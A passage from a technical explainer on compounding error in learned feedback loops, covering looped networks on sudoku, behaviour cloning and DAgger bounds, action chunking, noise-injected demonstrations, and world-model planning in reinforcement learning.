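The first task shows the largest effect. Each position could read only a window of five digits per pass, so information could travel at most four places at a time. Crossing a row of 512 digits therefore takes at least 128 passes, several times more than the network ever made in training. The networks with recall had learned a step that kept working over that many passes and then left the finished answer unchanged. Those without recall solved none of the long rows. Labovich suggests that the set of fixed points depends on the length of the row, and that what the network learned about choosing between them at 32 digits therefore did not help at 512.

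The chess results support looping much less strongly. The ordinary network did about as well as the best looped one, although it needed many more parameters. All the networks also solved far fewer of the hard chess puzzles, so 500 passes did not make up for a lack of training on such positions.

Recall alone did not make the loops reliable. Many of the better networks also used *outer normalisation*, which rescales the state at the end of each pass. The best networks with it solved 13 percentage points more of the hard sudoku puzzles and 4.5 points more of the hard chess puzzles than the best without it. Rescaling keeps the numbers from growing, which could itself help, and Labovich found that it also reduced amplification. In one sudoku network, the spectral radius at the fixed point was 0.96 with rescaling and 5.59 when Labovich removed rescaling from the calculation but kept the state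 the same.

A network that converges can safely run for more passes than it did in training. With a radius of 0.96, a small remaining error shrinks to about 29 per cent of its size over 30 passes, and to about a billionth over 500. Once the state is close to such a fixed point, extra passes barely change it, so they cannot spoil a correct answer.

Larger systems have been harder to extend in this way. Labovich cites Geiping and colleagues (2025), who built a large looped language model with both recall and outer normalisation. The model stayed stable, but its performance levelled off beyond the number of passes used in training.

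### Converged and wrong

Labovich also checked whether the sudoku networks that converge are the ones that solve puzzles. The table compares five networks. Some mix the puzzle directly into the state at the start of a pass, while in others the puzzle affects only the correction that the layer adds to the state. The learning rate is the size of the steps training takes when it adjusts the parameters.

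| Outer normalisation | Puzzle enters | Learning rate | Spectral radius | Runs that converged | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correction | 0.001 | 0.89 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |
| No | State | 0.001 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| Yes | State | 0.003 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| No | State | 0.003 | 0.97 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |
| No | Correction | 0.001 | None found | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |

The network in the fourth row converged on four of five puzzles, with a spectral radius that averaged below one each time, yet it solved none of the 10,000 hard puzzles. The most successful network converged on only two of the five. These five puzzles came from the easier set and are too few to rank the networks by how often they converge. But the fourth row still shows that a network can converge reliably without having learned to solve the problem.

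This can happen because the spectral radius can be below one whether the grid at the fixed point is right or wrong. Labovich therefore treats attraction to a fixed point as necessary but not sufficient for a dependable looped network. The condition also guarantees attraction only from states near the fixed point, without establishing how near, so a network can have a correct, stable solution that it never reaches from its usual starting state.

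For sudoku, the user can check the finished grid against the rules instead of relying on convergence. There is no equally simple check for a predicted protein structure or a molecule's energy, so it is more tempting to trust an answer because the model converged on it smoothly.

### When the state should keep changing

A fixed point is a sensible target when solving a sudoku puzzle, because the puzzle stays the same and has one answer. It is the wrong target in a rollout, since a learned weather model that reached a fixed point would predict the same weather at every later step.

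Methods that encourage convergence can therefore damage a rollout. Suppose a system has two variables and each step rotates its state by 90 degrees around a centre, so the state repeats every four steps and the spectral radius is exactly one. A Jacobian penalty that lowers the spectral radius to 0.95 would make the model look more stable, but the circle would shrink by 5 per cent on every step. After 100 steps it would be less than 1 per cent of its original size, even though the model's one-step error is only 5 per cent of the circle's radius.

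Some calculations need a network's state to keep changing and then settle. In the odd-or-even task, the state has to change for at least 128 passes while information crosses the row, and should stay still only after that. A training method that pushed the network to settle within the first 30 passes on every input would stop it from finishing the long rows. Labovich, following Bansal and colleagues, instead trained the network to give a correct answer at the end, so its state could keep changing until it had one.

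## Robot policies learned from demonstrations

ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van, was one of the first learned policies to control a real vehicle. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. He first trained it on simulated pictures of roads and later on the steering of a human driver. Training on the driver's steering is an example of *behaviour cloning*, the training of a policy by supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions.

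A careful driver rarely drifts, so the recordings contained hardly any examples of steering back to the middle of the lane. Pomerleau added artificial ones. A program shifted and rotated each camera image to approximate the view from another position, and paired the new image with steering that would bring the van back to the middle.

This worked because the program could calculate both the new view and the right correction. Both are much harder to calculate when a robot hand has knocked over a cup.

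### How the cost of mistakes grows with the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. Until its first disagreement, the policy does exactly what the expert would do. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run is at most Tε, the sum of the chances at each step. After that, at worst, it loses all T steps. The extra cost is therefore at most

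T × Tε = T²ε

The next table assumes ε is 1 per cent. The second column shows the average number of steps lost if the policy recovers at once from every mistake, and the third shows the loss if one mistake ruins the rest of the run.

| Steps in the task | Lost with instant recovery | Lost with no recovery | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

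If the policy never recovers from its errors, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 70. Beyond 100 steps, the loss grows more slowly only because it is already near its maximum.

Ross and colleagues cite an intermediate case from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With a 1 per cent error rate on correct inputs, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items. This is fewer than the 37 expected if every item after the first mistake were also wrong, because a second mistake can cancel the first.

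To measure how forgiving a task is, Ross and colleagues let the policy choose one action and then give the expert control for the rest of the task. They write u for the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost. If the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in its *own* runs, its extra cost is at most

uTε

The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert and replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and there are T replacements.

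If an expert can always recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total error grows only linearly with the horizon T. Where recovery may be impossible, such as at the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

The two bounds use different error rates. A held-out test of a cloned policy measures its error rate in situations from the expert's runs, but the linear bound uses the policy's error rate in situations from its own runs. Measuring that rate requires knowing what the expert would have done in situations the expert never encountered.

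### DAgger

Ross and colleagues obtained this information by asking the expert. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the program records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action that the expert would have taken.
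4. The program adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take over at random moments. This helps in the early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better policy will never reach. Like unrolled training, DAgger trains a model on inputs that the model produced.

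After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on the situations from all the rounds combined. The guarantee is therefore weak if no such policy can imitate the expert both in the middle of the road and at its edge.

The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This can be true of simple linear models, but not of neural networks in general. The basic guarantee allows unlimited runs in each round. With only a few, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee rises to the order of u²T².

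Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, produced a policy that still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

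The second test was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was right against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger collected many examples of Mario being stuck, each labelled with how to get free. Under its policy, Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long, or 3,030 when the expert had taken over some of the time in early training rounds.

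The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that read each letter separately got 82 per cent right. A model that also used the previous letter got 83.6 per cent right with teacher forcing and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. Most of the input is the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes do not affect.

In all three tests, an expert could label any situation with little effort. But a person labelling a robot's mistakes has to say how they would have moved the arm at each moment, without seeing the result of that movement.

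### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behaviour cloning does much better than the bound suggests if training uses the *log-loss*, the same loss used to train language models. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so it is very large when that probability is close to zero.

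A simplified case shows how the dependence on the horizon can disappear. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Log-loss training rejects any candidate that contradicts even one recorded action, because that candidate gave the action zero probability.

A candidate policy that departs from the expert at some point in 2 per cent of runs has a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 in a billion, of matching all 1,000 complete demonstrations. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them matches every demonstration is below 0.2 per cent. Training therefore almost certainly produces a policy that matches the expert from start to finish in at least 98 per cent of runs, however long the runs are.

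If the task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy loses at most 0.02 on average, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step pays up to 1, a departure can cost T, so the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does with DAgger. In general, the bound that Foster and colleagues prove for an expert who does not act at random is proportional to

(range of the total payoff) × log(number of candidates) / (number of demonstrations)

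In the older argument, the chance of a departure is the error per step multiplied by T. This overstates the chance when mistakes cluster in the same few runs. The argument also relies on a fixed error per step, although longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from.

The new bound requires the expert's policy, or one very close to it, to be among the candidates. It also requires the same policy to be used at every step, because a separate rule for each step would make the number of candidates grow with the horizon. The first condition probably did not hold in the racing game, because a linear formula cannot reproduce how a human drives.

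Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks 50 to 500 steps long and found that longer tasks did not need more demonstrations. One of the tests used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker whose actions are continuous, so they can take any value within a range.

### Why continuous actions are different

The proofs behind both bounds count a disagreement as all or nothing. This makes sense for pressing a button or choosing a word, but it also counts steering at 12.3001 degrees instead of the expert's 12.3 as a full disagreement. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the problem with a curve whose slope is never steeper than 1. From n exact samples, a program can learn such a curve to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero chance of getting a new point exactly right. The disagreement rate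 is then 100 per cent, and the T²ε bound is uninformative.

Rounding the actions to a fixed list would make exact matches possible, but it adds a rounding error at every step. The result then depends on how fast small errors grow in the loop.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially, even under conditions that seem safe. The system in their proof is stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. It is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert's policy is smooth, with no jumps or sharp bends, and contains no randomness. If the learned policy is also smooth and free of randomness, then in the worst case its error in use is at least proportional to

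1.05ᵀ × (error on the expert's data)

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may bend. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that need opposite responses, although the systems and their experts behave identically in the relevant demonstrations. Each system has two quantities, and the policy's action is added directly to them at every step. In these demonstrations, the first quantity is always zero. The second is not, but the expert's action cancels the effect it would otherwise have on the first.

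They differ only when the first quantity is not zero. The table shows the number that multiplies the first quantity at each step, for one version of the two systems and a policy that copies the demonstrated action exactly.

| Response to the first quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.125 | −0.969 |
| Expert A's (−1.125) | 0 | −2.094 |
| Expert B's (+0.969) | 2.094 | 0 |
| Best compromise (−0.078) | 1.047 | −1.047 |

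Each expert removes an error in its own system in one step but would more than double it in the other. The policy adds the same number to the two systems' error multipliers, so they always differ by 2.094. At least one multiplier must therefore have an absolute value of at least 1.047, and at 1.047 an error grows nearly a hundredfold in 100 steps.

Both systems are stable when left alone, but system A is stable only because the second quantity acts on the first and holds it down. The demonstrated action cancels this effect, so a policy that copies the demonstrations also removes the damping. Not copying them would keep the damping, but the policy would then fail to imitate the expert.

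In the full proof, half of the demonstrations start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no finite set of examples fully determines. The learned policy fits this curve with a small, ordinary learning error, which makes the first quantity non-zero on the next step. The expert never makes this error, so the demonstrations don't show how to correct it.

This is the problem of directions missing from the data again, now with the policy and its surroundings forming the loop.

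The result holds for any method that learns from demonstrations alone, even one that knows the task's cost function. It is consistent with the bound from Foster and colleagues, which requires a policy that can match the expert's actions exactly. It is also consistent with their Walker2d test, because it proves only that some systems are this hard, and Walker2d may not be one of them.

Simchowitz and colleagues also built their hard system in simulation and trained policies on it. As training continued, the policies' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when run on the system rose. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy in the comparison, because the system damps random disturbances, which kept the errors from accumulating.

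### Exceptions to the exponential result

A learner that knows how the system responds to actions can avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. The two-system argument holds only because the learner cannot tell which system it is in.

Policies that change over time can also avoid compounding error. In a simpler example by Simchowitz and colleagues, each step multiplies the state by either, say, 1.5 or −1.5, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy can subtract 1.5 times the state on one step and add 1.5 times the state on the next, so one of the two corrections must be right. If the state starts at 0.01 and the first correction is wrong, the error triples to 0.03, and the second correction then removes it completely. A policy with memory can do better by working out the sign from the first step.

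Choosing between the two responses at random also helps, but less reliably. Each step is equally likely to remove the error or triple it. After ten steps, only 1 run in 1,024 still has an error, but in that run it is 59,049 times its original size. A policy that switches between the responses depending on the size of the state can work without randomness or memory. However, it isn't smooth, because it has to switch more and more often as the state approaches zero.

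Some modern robot policies have similar properties. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can choose randomly between quite different actions. On the hard system, they made smaller errors than standard behaviour cloning.

Better data can also limit compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, provided that the expert keeps the system stable and the policies are smooth.

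Compounding error is worse in systems that are unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on two legs. Even if the expert keeps such a system stable, the error can double at every step until it reaches its maximum. In systems with enough dimensions, this holds for every policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations, including policies with memory or randomness, so the remaining option is to change the demonstrations.

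### Acting in chunks

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a series of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show why this can help prevent errors, although control engineers traditionally warn against observing less often.

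In the two-system example, errors grow because the policy reacts to them wrongly. A policy in the middle of a chunk doesn't react at all, so a system that is stable when left alone has time to damp the error. Suppose that each new observation can make an existing error five times larger, and that each step without one shrinks the error to 0.9 of its size. With chunks of 16 steps, the error shrinks overall, since 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.93. If each observation made the error 50 times larger, the chunks would need to be 38 steps long, only 22 steps longer, for the error to shrink.

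Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks of actions, a policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The proof assumes that the system is stable when left alone and that the policy would keep some imagined system stable, though the imagined system need not resemble the real one. The robot must also carry out the whole chunk, because predicting 16 actions, using only the first and then predicting again gives no protection against compounding error.

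The first test of chunking used a six-dimensional version of the hard system, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all fit the training data with errors of at most one millionth. When the policies were run, errors grew exponentially for the one that observed the system at every step, and chunking reduced this growth.

Zhang and colleagues next tested a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Engineers had also suggested that chunking might work because it makes up for things the robot cannot see, or because it helps when demonstrators do the same task in several ways. To rule out both explanations, the researchers used a trained policy as the expert, gave it and its imitators complete information about the scene, and removed all randomness from the expert's actions.

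They then varied separately how many actions a policy predicted and how many it carried out. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead made less difference. Success fell again when chunks became very long. At 20 actions a second, an arm carrying out 32 actions moves for 1.6 seconds without new information.

Chunking suits the arm because the policy only chooses positions for the hand. A separate fast controller moves the joints to those positions and corrects small deviations, so the arm and controller together are stable. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller. The technique can therefore help or harm performance, depending on what lies between the policy and the motors.

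### Demonstrations with added noise

For systems that chunking cannot help, Zhang and colleagues changed the demonstrations. In half of them, a program adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out. The disturbances push the system off its usual path, and the expert's next actions show how to return. The program records the action the expert chose, without the disturbance.

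Under this scheme, the error in use is at most proportional to

T × (error on the mixed demonstrations) / (size of the noise)²

The horizon contributes only a factor of T to this guarantee, compared with 2ᵀ in the result for undisturbed demonstrations. The proof requires that the expert keep the system stable and that the system and both policies be smooth. The noise must also stay below a limit set by the curvature of the system and policies. Up to that limit, more noise strengthens the guarantee.

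The noise doesn't have to push the system in every direction. A policy's mistakes affect the system only through its actions, and so does the noise. The noise therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where the system amplifies mistakes most, so those directions get the most examples. Directions that the actions hardly affect get few examples, but few are needed because the policy's mistakes have little effect there too.

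The undisturbed half of the data matters because noise can keep the expert away from its normal path. Suppose an expert always chooses the action that would return the system to zero in one step, but noise is added to every action. If the system has many dimensions, the noise almost always moves it some distance from zero, so the data contain hardly any examples at zero. A policy can fit such data perfectly and still act wrongly at zero, where an undisturbed expert would keep the system nearly all the time.

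Zhang and colleagues compared noise levels from 0 to 1 on HalfCheetah, in runs of 300 steps. The highest level changed each part of an action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Large noise improved the policy considerably when the program recorded the clean actions. Recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic, because the policy learned to imitate the noise. The exact share of runs without noise made little difference once there were enough runs with it.

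Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with DAgger and with DART, an earlier noise method that Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017. DART adjusts the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors, so it has to alternate between training the policy and collecting new demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues collected all their data at once and never ran the policy before training had finished. On HalfCheetah, their method did about as well as the other two, which had the same number of demonstrations split over five rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse, DAgger because its early policies were poor and DART because its noise was badly shaped.

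These results weaken the case that an expert has to watch the learned policy fail. However, the experts were trained policies in simulators, where a fall does no damage. Even there, the humanoid could tolerate only limited noise, since too much made the expert fall early. Random disturbances can break things on a real robot, and Zhang and colleagues note that such disturbances may be unsuitable for delicate work with the hands.

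### Corrections on real robots

Teams that work with real robots often let a person take over when the policy is about to fail. Like DAgger, this produces examples of recovery from the policy's own mistakes, but here the person controls the robot and sees the effect of each movement.

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a fixed procedure for these takeovers. The operator first moves the robot back to a situation covered by the training data, then completes the current part of the task. Training on both segments teaches the policy to retreat and try again, so a single mistake does less harm. On three real tasks for two-armed robots (hanging up a shirt, sealing a container with an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box), *RaC* outperformed the best earlier approach with about a tenth of the data collection time.

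The company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with the robot's own experience in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The policy is first trained on demonstrations, then runs on the robot while people step in to correct some of its mistakes. A second network estimates how likely each situation is to lead to success, and training uses these estimates to label actions as better or worse than expected. In use, the policy is given the "better" label, so it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

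On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Lowering the failure rate makes long runs like these much more likely. A robot that fails at 10 per cent of its attempts has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row, compared with 36 per cent for a robot that fails at 5 per cent.

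## Reinforcement learning with learned world models and learned values

A cloned policy needs an expert to copy, but in *reinforcement learning* an agent learns by trial and error without one. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a little below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The sum of these discounted rewards is the *return*.

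Trial and error is slow, and on a real robot it can cause damage. Many agents therefore learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action, and try out actions in it first. Agents can also learn to estimate the return from each state directly, by training those estimates on other estimates. Both methods create a feedback loop, and many agents combine them.

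### Planning inside a learned model

The drone controller in *SkyJEPA* is a typical planner. It randomly changes its previous plan to produce 512 candidate action sequences, and uses the model to roll each one out for 15 steps of 0.05 seconds. It scores every rollout by how closely the predicted flight follows the desired path and how much effort the motors need. The new plan is an average of the candidates, weighted heavily towards the best. The drone carries out only the first action, and the controller then plans again from the new state.

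Choosing the plans that score best in the model favors good plans, but it also favors plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 plans would all earn a return of 0 in reality, and that the model's errors in predicting those returns are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the highest of its 1,000 predictions will typically be about 3.2. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the chosen plan's predicted and actual returns.

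Errors outside the training data make this much worse. Suppose the true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, and that 10 of the 1,000 plans lead to unfamiliar states, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of the 990 familiar plans has a predicted return of about 4.6 and a true return of about 2.3. But in about 98 per cent of cases, an unfamiliar plan has the highest predicted return. Its true return is close to zero on average, because almost all of its predicted return is error.

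The planner picks actions for which the learned model's error is unusually large and favourable, which researchers call *model exploitation*. A held-out test can't measure this because it averages the error over recorded actions, not the ones the planner picks. The false profit peaks in the learned model of the vinyl acetate plant misled the search for good settings in the same way.

An agent that can still act in the real environment partly corrects the problem. It tries the overrated plan, records the disappointing result and retrains the model on it, much as DAgger collects examples of a policy's own mistakes. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't do this. Methods for such agents include MOPO (2020), which penalises uncertain predictions, MOReL (2020), which treats unfamiliar states as bad, and COMBO (2021), which lowers the estimated returns in those states. These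 methods also make the agent avoid unfamiliar plans that would have worked.

### From model error to return error

Song, Wang and Li (2026) prove in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* that the earlier bound on a rollout's error after k steps, ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), also holds for world models, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real system. Their proof assumes that the model and the real system receive the same sequence of actions.

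A bound on the return follows by adding up the effects on the rewards. Suppose an error of 1 in the state changes the reward by at most 1, and ignore discounting for now. The predicted return over H steps is then off by at most the sum of the state errors from step 1 to step H. If L is exactly 1, that sum is

εH(H + 1)/2

so the error in the return can grow with the square of the rollout length even though the error in the state grows only in proportion to it. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

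| Rollout length | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 123 |

If no prediction of a plan's value is off by more than B, the plan that looks best is at most 2B worse than the plan that is best. The worst case occurs when the model overestimates the first plan's value by B and underestimates the second's by B.

Discounting limits the damage from distant steps. Over an endless rollout, the error in the return is at most

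εγ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL)]

provided that γL is below one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 9.1 for L = 0.9 and 99 for L = 1. For L = 1.1 there is no finite bound, because the state error can grow faster than the discount shrinks it.

As before, ε has to cover every state the rollouts reach, which here includes states the planner selects because the model is wrong there.

### What drives long-horizon error

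Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested whether the system, the data or the model most affects error over long rollouts. Their main test system had a state of three numbers, a linear rule for the next state, random actions and a little noise. They could set all of the rule's eigenvalues to any value. They trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on 100 others.

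The eigenvalues had the largest effect on the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly as they approached one, and above one the errors grew too fast to plot. When the eigenvalues were well below one, the error soon levelled off instead of compounding, and all eigenvalues under 0.25 gave similar errors.

The random actions came second, and removing their effect cut the error about 100-fold. That reduction is only weak evidence about compounding, however, because Lambert and colleagues drew a new rule for how actions affect the state for each trajectory, so no model could have learned it. In most real tasks, an action has the same effect each time.

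More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster along the rollout. Raising the noise from 10 to 15 times its normal level made predictions about 15 times worse. Increasing the state from 3 numbers to 81 had little effect on how fast the error grew, as long as the researchers kept the strength of the connections between the numbers the same. When they didn't, the larger systems amplified differences more and the errors rose rapidly.

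The model's design mattered least on this system, where changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data had minimal effects. Even a linear model, or one that always predicted zero, had errors comparable to a neural network's. Zero is a good guess for a stable system that stays near zero, but a planner couldn't use that model to choose between actions, because it predicts the same result for all of them.

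On three simulated robots, model design made more difference, but no design was best on all of them. Lambert and colleagues therefore recommend testing several designs on each new task. Their finding that the system matters more than the design also depends on the system being easy to learn. For the chaotic equations that Bangera and Gupta studied, some network designs amplified errors more than ten times as much as others.

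In many of the simulated tasks, the error eventually levelled off, but usually only after the predictions had become too inaccurate for a planner to use for control.

### Short rollouts and ensembles

MBPO, an influential method that Janner and colleagues published in 2019, keeps rollouts short. The agent picks states from its record of the real environment and runs the model for a few steps from each, rather than simulating a task from start to finish. It then adds the results to the real data on which it trains its policy. In the earlier example with L = 1.1, the bound on the state error was 1,378 after 100 steps, but it is 0.06 after 5. Many short rollouts can still cover every part of a long task, because they start from states the agent has already visited.

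As Lambert and colleagues point out, short rollouts lose much of the ability to look ahead, which is the reason for having a model. An action whose benefit comes 50 steps later looks useless in a 5-step rollout. Agents usually add a learned estimate of the return from the last predicted state onward, which makes the planner depend less on the world model and more on that estimate.

PETS (Chua et al., 2018) used an ensemble of models that each predict a range of possible next states. The planner scores a plan by its average result across many sampled rollouts, so a plan that looks good because of one model's error will often look worse in the others. If five models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them would reduce it to 0.45. The best-looking of 1,000 equally worthless plans would then be overrated by 1.4 instead of 3.2. Errors that the models share don't average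 out, and disagreement between models can be low even far from the training data.

According to Lambert and colleagues, planners built on such models commonly looked 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little testing of whether that was the right distance. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the planning horizon and the model's training while PETS learned greatly improved its results.

### Rollouts in a latent space

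Many recent agents use a *latent model* instead of predicting observations. The model compresses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The Dreamer agents, which Hafner and colleagues began developing in 2019, train their policies on latent rollouts. TD-MPC2, from 2024, plans with short latent rollouts and a learned estimate of the return after each rollout ends.

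A model that predicts latent states still runs in a feedback loop, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. But the latent state can leave out details such as sensor noise. A model of full observations has to predict those details, and its errors in them become part of its next input.

*SkyJEPA* uses a *compounding ratio* to measure how much this helps. The ratio is a model's error at a given step of a rollout divided by its error at the same step with teacher forcing. A ratio of 1 means that running on its own predictions did not increase the model's error. For a network that predicted the drone's state directly, the ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached 2.4 by step 60, three seconds into the flight. The latent model's ratio was about 1.4 at step 60. By then, the direct model's error was also growing about twice as fast, by 0.23 per step compared with 0.11.

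The latent model had the higher ratio for roughly the first ten steps. Both errors are small in those steps, so slight differences can change the ratio a lot. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that is equally bad with true and predicted inputs has a perfect ratio of 1.

The errors in position and orientation show more clearly where the improvement came from. The physics column describes how each model used the known equations of motion, such as the one that defines velocity as the rate of change of position.

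| Model | Use of physics | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Direct | Penalty in training | 7.12 m | 49.1° |
| Latent | None | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Latent | Equations built in | 1.43 m | 4.7° |
| Latent, trained to reconstruct the state | Equations built in | 1.53 m | 5.3° |

Moving to a latent space cut the position error by about a third. Building in the equations, so that the network only had to supply corrections, then cut it by almost three quarters. The comparison doesn't include a direct model with the equations built in, so it can't show how much of the final accuracy requires a latent space. Training may also have contributed, because the latent model learned from 20-step rollouts, whereas direct models of motion commonly learn from single steps.

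In outdoor flights, the latent model's advantage was much smaller. The controller flew five different paths, five times each, with models trained only in simulation. With the latent model, its average position error was 0.24 metres on a circle and 0.45 metres on the fastest path, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 metres with the direct model. That is an improvement of 26 to 38 per cent, compared with a sixfold improvement in the long rollouts. The controller looks only 0.75 seconds ahead and starts again from a measured state after every action, so it never runs the model long enough for most of the difference to appear.

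### Predicting several steps at once

Another way to reduce compounding error is to feed the model's predictions back into it fewer times. Song and colleagues' world model takes the current latent state and a series of planned actions, and predicts all the resulting states in one pass. Their policy must also choose the whole series at once, because choosing each action after seeing the previous result would require the model to predict one step at a time.

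This also addresses a problem with derivatives. Some agents improve their policy by differentiating the predicted return with respect to the policy's parameters. In an ordinary rollout, this calculation multiplies one Jacobian per step, and each Jacobian includes how both the model and the policy respond to the state. If a typical step multiplies the derivative by 1.5, ten steps multiply it by about 58. If a typical step halves it, ten steps shrink it to about a thousandth. The policy updates are then either far too large or too small for the agent to learn much.

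Song and colleagues tested their method on 19 tasks for a simulated humanoid with 61 controls, including walking, climbing stairs and opening doors. Their method had the best average score of those they compared, including TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. Training for 200,000 steps of walking took 1.74 hours, compared with 3.57 for TD-MPC2. Choosing an action took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 40.8 for TD-MPC2, because the policy acts without planning.

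Song and colleagues then kept the policy that chooses several actions but replaced the world model with one that predicts a single step and is run repeatedly. The score for walking fell from 954 to 22, and for running from 629 to 10. Their main tests used a horizon of only three steps, so accumulated prediction error is unlikely to explain the drop. They attribute it to the unstable derivatives, which they also observed directly in an older method that multiplies Jacobians step by step.

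When the model predicted several steps at once, performance was best with horizons of two and four steps and fell at five. Error still rose with the horizon, because states further ahead are harder to predict even when the model isn't fed its own predictions, but it rose more slowly than in a step-by-step rollout.

The robot carries out only the first action of each series. For a cloned policy, this removes the protection that action chunks give against compounding error. This method uses the series to train the policy, and carrying out one action at a time lets the robot respond to each new observation. On a real four-legged robot that had to balance on its hind legs for 20 seconds, the method succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and a standard method without a world model succeeded in 4 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to establish a difference.

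Planning still helped on the harder tasks. When the researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to their trained agent, the running score rose from 629 to 865, while the walking score, already near its maximum, fell slightly.

Larger chunks could also make long rollouts practical. If the model predicts ten steps at a time, a 100-step rollout takes ten passes. MAC, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this approach to learn from fixed recordings over longer horizons.

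### Imagined phone screens

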